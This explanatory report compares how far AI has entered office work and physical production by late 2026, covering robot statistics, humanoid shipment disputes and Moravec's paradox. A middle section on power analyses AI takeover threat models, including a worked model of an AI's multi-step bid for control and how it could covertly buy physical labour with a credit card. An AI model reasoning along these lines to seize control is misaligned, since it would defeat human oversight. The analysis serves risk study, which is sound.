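# Why physical automation lags behind cognitive automation, and what the lag means for the power of advanced AI

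## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering software, office and administrative work faster than it is entering factories, mines, construction and repair. A company might soon leave its accounts, purchase orders and most of its code to an AI system and still need electricians to wire the data centre that runs it. Economists, roboticists and forecasters disagree, in some cases by decades, about how long such a split would last. They also disagree about who would hold power during it.

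Something like that company already exists on a very small scale. The start-up Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna had job advertisements online within five minutes, interviewed applicants by phone, hired two people and found contractors to paint the shop. Andon Labs helped with the permits. Luna is not an especially good manager. It once picked Afghanistan from a drop-down menu while looking for a painter. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had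 been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had to be reminded of the attendance rules it had written.

One gift shop proves little about an economy, but data centres are better evidence, at least about physical work. The largest projects need hundreds of electricians on site for a year or more, according to EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*, a trade article for electrical contractors. In a 2026 survey described in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 58% of construction firms said that data-centre projects were increasing the competition for workers.

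In this report, cognitive work means information processing that a person could do remotely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, drafting contracts and most engineering design. Holden Karnofsky uses much the same test in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Cold Takes, where he imagines an AI that has no body but can do whatever a human could do at a remote keyboard. Physical production means moving, making, building or repairing material things, and includes mining, energy and construction as well as manufacturing. Many occupations involve both kinds of work; an electrician, for example, does cognitive work when pricing a job and physical production when installing the cable.

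Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, whether or not it has machines to act through. Other definitions treat the machines differently, sometimes only implicitly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of an American lead in AI, uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which Ajeya Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Read literally, that definition includes physical work such as bricklaying. A system could become superhuman in the cognitive sense well before it met OpenAI's definition, so people who think they disagree about dates may only disagree about whether physical work counts. Cotra warns in another Planned Obsolescence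 post that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

AI integration is how much of an activity AI systems carry out or direct. The test is how far output would fall if the AI vanished. Integration is deep if most of the output would be lost and shallow if people would barely notice the loss. Cotra applies the same kind of test to both people and machines in Planned Obsolescence. She writes that removing every person from farming would cut output by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because combine harvesters still need drivers. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines complement each other. Deep AI integration therefore does not make people dispensable, since an office could be unable to function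 if it lost either its AI or its staff.

Nobody has a principled threshold for "deep". Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, and she admits the number is arbitrary. The result of the removal test also depends on how long people have to adapt. A firm that lost its accounting AI overnight might miss payroll that month but have hired bookkeepers within a few months. For questions of power, the integration that matters is the kind people cannot undo quickly. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) warns that if nobody notices failures until AI is integral to the running of society, correcting them may be very difficult or impossible.

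### Capability, use and mechanisation

News about automation tends to conflate what AI can do, how widely it is used, and how mechanised the activity already was before AI.

What AI can do and how much it is used can differ even in office work, where nothing has to be built. OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped construct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Firms may be slow to adopt what already works, but the benchmark may also leave out much of what a job involves, which Epoch AI considers at least part of the explanation. A high score with little economic effect is therefore weak evidence of slow adoption, because AI may be less capable than the score suggests.

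The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for can be wider in physical production, because AI needs robots to do physical work. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, imagines AI systems that would be capable of running everything they depend on, including power stations, while people still build and maintain those stations because nobody has handed the job over. The AI would have the skill but not the robots, and if the people disappeared, it might not be able to build robots before the grid failed. She doubts that companies would leave this gap for long once AI had the skill, but she treats this as a prediction about companies, separate from any prediction about AI.

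Mechanisation is distinct from AI integration, so "deep physical integration" does not have to mean robots. A car plant can have hundreds of robot arms repeating the same programmed weld, yet use so little AI that production would continue without it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical output could grow once AI can do human work, describes physical labour today as a mixture of people and specialised robots, with humans ultimately directing the process. A warehouse could instead have few machines and deep AI integration, with people lifting every box by hand while an AI system watches through their phone cameras and tells each of them which box to lift next. Forethought calls this arrangement AI-directed human labour and expects it to arrive before fully autonomous factories, because it requires progress only in cognitive abilities.

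Mechanisation does affect how easily a country could bring AI into its factories later. A highly mechanised plant is full of actuators, which are devices that turn a command into physical motion or force, such as motors, valves and robot arms. Computers already control many of them. Putting an AI system in control of those is presumably easier than putting one in control of an excavator with hand levers. So if two countries have equally little AI in their factories, the more mechanised one could be much closer to having a lot of it.

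### Four starting positions

If superhuman AI arrives, the economy will already have adopted AI to some extent. Digital and physical integration could each be deep or shallow at that point, which gives four possible states of the world.

| Digital integration | Physical integration | The world when superhuman AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Deep | AI runs the offices and directs factories, mines and power grids; removing it would stop both |
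| Deep | Shallow | AI keeps the books and writes the code; people, and machines that people run, still make and mend things |
| Shallow | Deep | AI directs plants, mines and vehicles while people still run the offices, banks and ministries |
| Shallow | Shallow | Superhuman AI exists in a few laboratories, and the economy works much as it did before |

If AI keeps spreading faster in offices than in factories, the world is heading for deep digital and shallow physical integration, at least for a while. The reverse would be hard to reach, because it would take something like strict rules against AI in offices alongside a national drive to automate industry.

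The classic stories about AI takeover mostly assume that both kinds of integration are shallow. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, summarises the standard version, in which an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, escapes onto the internet, secretly gathers resources and then strikes. He also describes a "gradual takeover", in which companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems until they depend on them. By the end of that story, both kinds of integration are deep. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a gradual takeover does not require an AI that seeks power, because firms that keep humans in charge would lose business to firms that do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in scenarios of this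 kind, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence.

### Why the mix might matter

A group has leverage when it can get its way because others would lose more than it would if cooperation stopped. Electricians have leverage over the owner of a half-built data centre if the owner would lose more from a work stoppage than the electricians would. A mild form of this leverage already shows up in pay. Skillit, a hiring platform for the building trades, told Scripps News that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than jobs on other construction projects.

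Kulveit and colleagues build a theory of politics on the same idea. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well in large part because they could not run without people. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Once employers have AI alternatives, unions lose leverage, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens feel represented. If AI were deeply integrated into digital work but not physical work, accountants would have little leverage left, while electricians could still halt the economy if enough of them acted together. The AI side would have some leverage too, since switching off a system that handles payroll, orders and code would hurt the people who switched it off.

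A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, which is far more than leverage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Sotala quotes: advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Sotala adds a lesser category, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people but not necessarily enough for world domination. A country could also hold a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports the claim that sole possession of powerful AI might give a state such a lead even over nuclear-armed rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) casts doubt on this, arguing that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only current systems but not one that is slightly behind.

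Both papers emphasize how capable the AI is. The mix of integration suggests a further hypothesis, that the more deeply AI is already integrated, the smaller the advantage in intelligence it needs to dominate. An AI in charge of production would need only a small edge over whoever opposed it. An AI without machines would need a larger edge, because it would first have to obtain machines or the cooperation of the people who have them.

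Suppose that an AI's bid for control takes several steps, that each step succeeds 90% of the time, and that one failure exposes the whole attempt. With two steps left, the bid succeeds 81% of the time. With ten, it succeeds about 35% of the time. To get back to 81% over ten steps, the AI would have to cut its failure rate per step from 10% to about 2%. Real attempts would be less tidy, because steps are not independent and some failures allow a second try, but an AI that already controls some of the resources it needs would still have fewer steps left.

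Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee dares to go against it. In both cases, position gives a degree of power that would otherwise require brilliance. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) applies the same idea to speed. An AI that needs humans to manufacture better hardware can improve that hardware only as fast as they can make it, unless manufacturing is largely automated by then.

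Karnofsky nearly states the claim on Cold Takes. He argues that AI no more capable than humans could still defeat humanity through numbers and resources, since the computing power that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He expects that, by default, people would place these copies throughout the economy, possibly in control of robots and weapons. Yet he also thinks it could be "even more dangerous" if people held back and ran very few AIs, because one that escaped could copy itself onto idle servers with little competition for them. This weakens the claim, since a hostile system in an economy full of AI would have more to seize but also more rivals, unless the systems all took the same side. Karnofsky assumes that they would coordinate. Someone who expects many systems with different makers and conflicting goals should put much less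 weight on integration and more on which systems control what.

The claim also matters more at some levels of intelligence than at others. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the premise that an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. The starting position hardly matters for such an AI, because it can take another route if one is closed. If there are only a few routes and each might fail, the AI has to weigh the consequences of a failed attempt. Shallow physical integration could close some routes. This would make the most difference to systems somewhat better than people, and the least to systems so far ahead that they could overcome a shortage of machines through persuasion or invention.

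For countries, the equivalent question is whether a state can gain a lasting lead by using AI more, without having the best AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that AI systems able to replace human workers directly could bring a large economic advantage without any further gain in capability. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two rival economies and separately tracks how good each one's AI is, how intensively it deploys that AI, and how much hardware it has. In some simulations, a modest early lead grows into lasting dominance without runaway improvement in AI, because deployment produces learning and profit, and the profit pays for more hardware. In others, the follower catches up. However, the model assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, which is disputed for physical production.

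Luna's shop illustrates a further difficulty with the claim. The agent had no arms, but it got the walls painted by paying for the work with a credit card. An AI without machines could buy a good deal of physical work in the same way, as long as its requests looked ordinary. Shallow physical integration would then be only a small handicap to an AI that sought control covertly. It would be a large one if the AI acted openly, because workers would know who their requests came from.

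## How far AI has entered office work and factories by late 2026

Statisticians measure office AI by counting programs, firms and conversations, and factory automation by counting machines. Hardly anyone applies the removal test to either, so the available figures measure integration only indirectly. Some of the most quoted figures barely measure AI at all.

### AI in office work

IDC, a market research firm, estimates that over 60% of enterprise applications (the programs companies use for accounts, orders, maintenance and so on) now include some kind of AI assistant, and that roughly 20% go further, towards agents. These estimates don't measure how much people use the features. An assistant that nobody opens counts as much as one that drafts every invoice, so the 60% is compatible with AI doing most of a company's office work or almost none of it. IDC's hardware forecasts don't measure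 use either. It expects generative-AI phones and PCs to make up 39.7% and 19.6% of 2026 shipments respectively, but many people will buy these phones for other reasons, such as the camera.

Surveys of firms give a better measure of actual use. Bonney, Breaux, Buffington and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In the winter of 2023–24, about 18% of firms in the information sector said yes, roughly 13 times the 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Adoption has risen steeply since then, so those levels are out of date. Even a yes from a construction firm might only mean that someone in the office writes bids with a chatbot while the crew on site works as before.

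Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use its Claude models for. The first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2025), matched millions of conversations to the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of the conversations, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.1%. About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. The sample covers one company's customers, and Claude was popular with programmers, so it probably overstates programming's share of all AI use. It also doesn't measure how many of the answers people used.

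### How much work is physical

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, classified American occupations using survey answers about what each job involves. For example, they ruled out jobs with daily outdoor work and jobs in which operating vehicles or machines is very important. They estimated that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. These are roughly the cognitive jobs, so the other 63% of jobs and 54% of wages give a rough estimate of the physical share.

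That estimate is too high for physical production, because it includes nurses, waiters and shop assistants, who have to be present but do not make or repair things. According to payroll figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, mining, construction and manufacturing provide about one American job in seven. That count leaves out mechanics, lorry drivers and power-station crews, though it includes the manufacturers' accountants. The share of jobs in physical production therefore probably lies well above a seventh and well below 63%. It should be higher in poorer countries, where Dingel and Neiman found that people could do fewer jobs from home.

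### Industrial robots

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 11% more than the year before. Growth of 9% means a net gain of about 410,000, so around 190,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count. The stock has more than doubled in seven years. At 2025's growth rate, the robot doubling time (the time a stock of robots and other production machines takes to double) would be about eight years. The Federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

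These statistics are good by the standards of the field. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Sources Methods WR 2025 Industrial Robots*, member suppliers and national associations must submit their data, and the Federation uses secondary sources for companies that do not report.

Counts of industrial robots do not show how many use AI, however. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that can move in three or more directions, so an arm that only repeats a programmed weld qualifies. In learned control, by contrast, a neural network trained on examples works out the movement from cameras and other sensors, so the robot can cope with a part at an odd angle. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) describes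 robots that use AI to work independently as "becoming more common", a phrase too vague to show how many are in use.

The closest available figure is for China, where IDC estimates that the market for AI industrial robots was worth about 5.74 billion yuan in 2025. It counts robots that use AI to perceive, learn, decide and act, unlike traditional robots, which rely mainly on preset programs. About 3.62 billion yuan went on AI versions of established types, such as jointed arms, mobile manipulators and collaborative robots (arms that can work next to people). Humanoids accounted for about 2.11 billion yuan, mostly in demonstrations and trials.

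The 3.62 billion yuan is a little over $500 million. The International Federation of Robotics values annual installations of industrial robots worldwide at $16.7 billion, so China's AI versions make up about 3% of global spending. China installs 59% of the world's new robots. If it also accounted for 59% of the spending, the AI versions would make up 5% to 6% of the Chinese market.

This estimate is crude because the two values may refer to different years, and IDC's includes software and services, which makes the share look larger. If 5% of the robots installed in 2025 used learned control, that would be 30,000 machines, or 0.6% of the world's stock. Older robots with AI upgrades would add to that, but learned control probably runs no more than a few per cent of industrial robots.

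The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* uses collaborative robots as a proxy for the AI-integrated robots of the future. This may be a sensible way to guess which manufacturers will do well, but it would be a poor measure of AI use in factories today, because a collaborative robot can run a preset program like any other robot.

Robot statistics also leave out AI that controls other equipment. In an article for IDC, the analyst Gunjan Bassi describes a manufacturer whose curing ovens had heated unevenly and produced defects for years. Consultants built an AI model to control the sequence of the fans, the defects stopped, and the consultants left. About three months later the defects came back, worse than before. The operators had propped open a back door to cool the plant in summer, which let in a draught that the model's designers had not planned for. The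 operators used to compensate for the draught by hand, but stopped once the AI took over. The quality of the product had come to depend on AI, although the ovens used no robots.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoids get a large share of the publicity about robots but are a small part of the market. Makers shipped over 16,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research reported by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. At the rate the International Federation of Robotics forecasts for 2026, factories would have installed about 490,000 industrial robots in the same nine months, or about 13 for every humanoid shipped.

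The third-quarter total was well above the first half's average of 11,000 robots per quarter, but factories were not the main reason. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, accounts for about half of the increase. Its total rose from roughly 1,000 robots in the first six months to over 3,000 in the third quarter, helped by a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions.

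Market researchers disagree about the number of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000. IDC counted close to 25,000, according to *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that also lists IDC's counts for individual makers. The counts for the two largest makers, Agibot and Unitree, help show where the researchers disagree.

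| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | 5,000 |
| All other makers (by subtraction) | about 4,800 | about 5,300 | about 11,400 |
| Total | about 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |

One known dispute is over whether robots on wheels count as humanoids. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree objects to counting some Agibot robots that have a human-like torso on a wheeled base. This dispute cannot explain the whole difference between Smart Analytics Global's and Counterpoint's counts, because their counts for Unitree also differ by at least 1,100, and Unitree's main product walks on two legs. Some of the gap may come from timing, since a robot can leave the factory in June and reach its buyer in July, or from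 how far each firm trusts the makers' own claims.

IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's because it counts about twice as many robots from companies other than the two leaders, though its counts for both leaders are lower. Some of these extra robots may be small, cheap models for private buyers. IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026) mentions that makers have begun selling such models online for children's education and companionship. Yeniçağ's list does not show whether such models explain the difference. About 7,700 of IDC's 25,000 robots came from companies outside what the list presents as the top ten, even though the smallest company on it shipped only dozens.

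Other counts are higher still. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counts 36,000 humanoids sold in the same six months, for revenue of $540 million, according to *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. That is an average of $15,000 per robot, compared with IDC's $29,600. Since Frost & Sullivan reports many more robots but less revenue than IDC, it is probably counting cheaper machines that IDC leaves out. A Chinese industry group claims over 40,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026).

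The figures for 2025 also vary, from about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped (TechNode, 2026, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*) to over 20,000 produced (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). Growth rates are even less reliable. In January, IDC put 2025 shipments at around 18,000, an increase of 508% (CGTN, 2026). By July, it was reporting an increase of 800% for nearly the same total, which implies that it had cut its estimate for 2024 by about a third.

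### What the humanoids are doing

The trackers disagree even more about how humanoids are used than about their numbers. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* gives Counterpoint's full breakdown for the first half of 2026: 33.6% of humanoids were used in entertainment and performance, 27% in data production and research, 19% in greeting or guiding visitors, 12.8% in manufacturing, and 4.9% in logistics. In data production, people put a robot through movements to record training data for other robots.

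Smart Analytics Global, on the other hand, says that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) took this as a sign that humanoids are starting to "clock in for work". But the figure may include entertainment, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, logistics and guiding visitors add up to only 37%, and adding entertainment brings the total to 70%, though the match could be a coincidence.

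IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's. According to IT之家, 69% of humanoids went to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. The trend away from shows and laboratories is probably real, since all three trackers report a decline in these uses or a rise in others, but Smart Analytics Global's 70% is weak evidence about factories.

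About 3,900 humanoids went into manufacturing and logistics in six months, going by Counterpoint's shares. The International Federation of Robotics' forecast for the year works out at about 330,000 industrial robots per half-year, more than 80 times as many. Many of the 3,900 were trial units. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi, quoted by IT之家, considers humanoids in manufacturing and warehousing still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects more visible growth there in the first half of 2027. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* was more optimistic. It forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, about four times the share that manufacturing and logistics had in early 2026.

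Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, estimates that only around 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, and that most of those projects were small and depended on subsidies, strategic investors or ties between supplier and customer. He expects near-term deployments to be only partly autonomous, with fixed rules or teleoperation (remote control by a person) for some tasks. Shipment figures include teleoperated humanoids, even though a person still does much of their work.

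### The two sides together

| What the source counts | Figure | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office work** | | | |
| Enterprise applications with an AI assistant | over 60% | 2026 | IDC |
| Enterprise applications moving towards agents | roughly 20% | 2026 | IDC |
| Claude conversations on computing and mathematical work | 37% | published early 2025 | Handa and colleagues |
| **Physical production** | | | |
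| Industrial robots in operation, with or without AI | 5 million | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| New industrial robots, with or without AI | over 600,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Chinese sales of AI-driven industrial robots, including humanoids | about 5.74 billion yuan | 2025 | IDC |
| Humanoids shipped for all uses | over 38,000 | January to September 2026 | IT之家, from Counterpoint |
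| Share of humanoids that went into manufacturing | about 13% | January to June 2026 | Counterpoint Research |

The rows have no common unit, so they can't be used to calculate the gap between offices and factories. They also don't measure how much anyone depends on the AI. Two insurers could each have an assistant in every program they own, but without it one might lose an hour a week while the other could not pay claims. No row covers the plant with the curing ovens, which had come to depend on its AI.

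## Moravec's paradox and whether it predicts the order of automation

AI's head start in office work fits an observation that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. People now often cite a much broader version, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. If that were true, a forecaster could predict the order of automation by ranking jobs from hardest to easiest for people.

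Moravec made a narrower claim, comparing only reasoning with perception and movement. He could be right about those even if most individual tasks broke the broader rule. Critics mostly attack the broader rule, while the paradox's more careful defenders hold something closer to his claim.

### Why movement might be hard for machines

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Moravec argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement draw on a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that people struggle with it because it is new to them, not because it is intrinsically difficult.

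Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, learned a similar lesson from building a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a machine that could play with children's building blocks. Minsky recalls in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot had to recognise its own hand, for example, and avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building. Minsky argues that people found this difficulty surprising because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If he is right, how simple a task feels is weak evidence of how much computation it requires.

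Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted researchers to follow evolution's path, according to University at Buffalo's *Brooks* (2003), a set of course notes on his work. They would start with simple but complete creatures, such as robotic insects that could sense and move in the real world, and build up to reasoning from there. AI did not develop in that order. Language models learned to write essays and code without having bodies, which is evidence against Brooks's route to intelligence but not against his view that mobility and vision are the hard part.

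Moravec later turned the paradox into a forecast. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he compared computing power to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2047. His order looks right so far, with one partial exception. Chatbots can converse fluently, which is a large part of social interaction, while robots still lack a person's hand-eye coordination.

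### Erdil's version of the argument

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that the age of a skill could not be the whole explanation. Communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil therefore based his version of the argument on estimates of what the brain does.

Erdil first estimates the brain's computing power. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each one fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does about as much work as one multiplication and one addition. The brain therefore performs between 1e14 and 1e16 operations a second (100 trillion to 10,000 trillion), roughly as many as a single H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so all their learning up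 to that age takes between 1e23 and 1e25 operations. According to Erdil, the leading AI systems were already trained with at least this many operations, and on much more data. If their learning algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Its algorithms are not better for everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

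The human genome is too small to store a trained brain, which limits what evolution could have passed on. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes at two bits per pair, so it is more than 100,000 times too small. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the argument works with either figure.) The genome can specify the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest after birth. If Erdil is right, people inherit a very good method of learning from their own experience, plus eyes, ears and other equipment to go with it, rather than the billion years of experience in Moravec's account.

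Evolution would have produced such a method only for skills that are old and that greatly affect how many descendants an animal leaves. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The kind of reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent. Communication is old, but for most of its history being good at it did little for an animal whose companions were bad at it. Erdil acknowledges that this assumes there were better designs for evolution to find. If evolution had found the best design early, the extra time would have made no difference. His evidence that the extra time did help is that AI performs poorly at some of these tasks, which is also what he is trying to explain.

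Erdil thinks moving around looks easy because people judge the difficulty of a task by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. A skill that has been under selection for a long time varies little between people, so hardly anyone stands out. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Chess therefore seems harder than talking, and talking harder than controlling one's muscles, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

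From this he infers that AI should automate a task earlier the wider the gap between the median person and the best, among people who have trained for equally long. He offers this to forecasters as one signal among many, and it has exceptions. Almost every adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the gap is close to zero, yet a computer can play it perfectly too. Surgeons presumably differ a good deal in skill even after the same training, which should put surgery early on the list, but Erdil puts it late because it demands dexterity.

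Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised another problem. One pointed out that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players move in ways that hardly anyone could match with any amount of training. Another replied that evolution did not select for those sports, and that walking and running are better examples. The best marathon runners take about 2 hours, and a random 30-year-old could walk the distance in about 9. Giving a random person the same 4.5 times as much time to think would not help them beat a chess champion. The comparison is suggestive, but marathon times and chess wins have no common scale, and a forecaster would have to invent one to use Erdil's signal across very different jobs.

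### The order he derived, two years on

In December 2024 Erdil named four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate early, at least in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that does not depend on physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because he thought it required complex perception or movement. He did not include teachers and pharmacists, even though they usually work in person, because he thought their work did not require either.

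Events since then fit this list fairly well, but some of the predictions were easy. Image and music generators already existed when Erdil wrote, and programming already dominated the Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed in a study published in early 2025. Mathematics is a better test. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, cite recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Few people would have said that in 2024. The evidence on management is thinner, because Luna, the AI shop manager, has staff but runs only one gift shop, whereas Erdil had large organisations in mind. At the other end of the list, nothing suggests that robots are about to take work from plumbers or mechanics, though two years is a short time to judge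 by.

A more serious problem is that a forecaster with no theory of evolution could have produced nearly the same list. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) distinguishes between extrapolating from what AI can already do and reasoning from first principles, such as the brain's resources and the availability of training data, and favours the second method for predicting what comes next. But in December 2024 both methods would have put software early and plumbing late, so the outcome doesn't show which is better. Comparing them would require a task on which their predictions differ.

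Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the whole American labour market. He had three AI models rate over 19,000 occupational tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge (know-how nobody has written down) the task needs, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The lowest-scoring occupations included riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters.

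This is closer to a restatement of Erdil's theory than to independent support for it, because the ratings measure how well tasks fit the theory's criteria, not whether they have been automated. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in his instructions may have influenced the models' ratings, since he used debugging software to illustrate abundant data. His scores have a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index of exposure to language models, but they correlate negatively with three prominent indices of job exposure from before language models. Erdil's theory may succeed where the older methods failed, but the reversal is a reason for caution about any ranking of this kind, including Schaal's.

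### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan's most basic complaint, in a January 2026 critique in AI as Normal Technology, is that AI researchers repeat the paradox as fact although nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. The outcome would depend heavily on the sample, and he thinks researchers have an unrepresentative one in mind.

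AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, because there is nothing left to discover. They also pay little attention to tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because progress seems unlikely. Football is easy for people and hard for robots, so it makes an excellent research problem. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers, and companies invest heavily in it because it makes people more productive. The tasks that get attention are therefore those on which people and machines have opposite strengths.

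To see how strong this effect can be, suppose only 100 tasks exist, and researchers discuss every task on which people and AI differ but only one in twenty of the others.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 40 tasks, 2 discussed | 10 tasks, 10 discussed |
| Hard for people | 10 tasks, 10 discussed | 40 tasks, 2 discussed |

Among all 100 tasks, 80% of those that are easy for people are also easy for AI, and the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is +0.6. Among the 24 tasks that researchers discuss, only 2 of the 12 that are easy for people are easy for AI, and the correlation is about −0.67. The selection of tasks for discussion creates the paradox, even though nobody has misjudged any single task.

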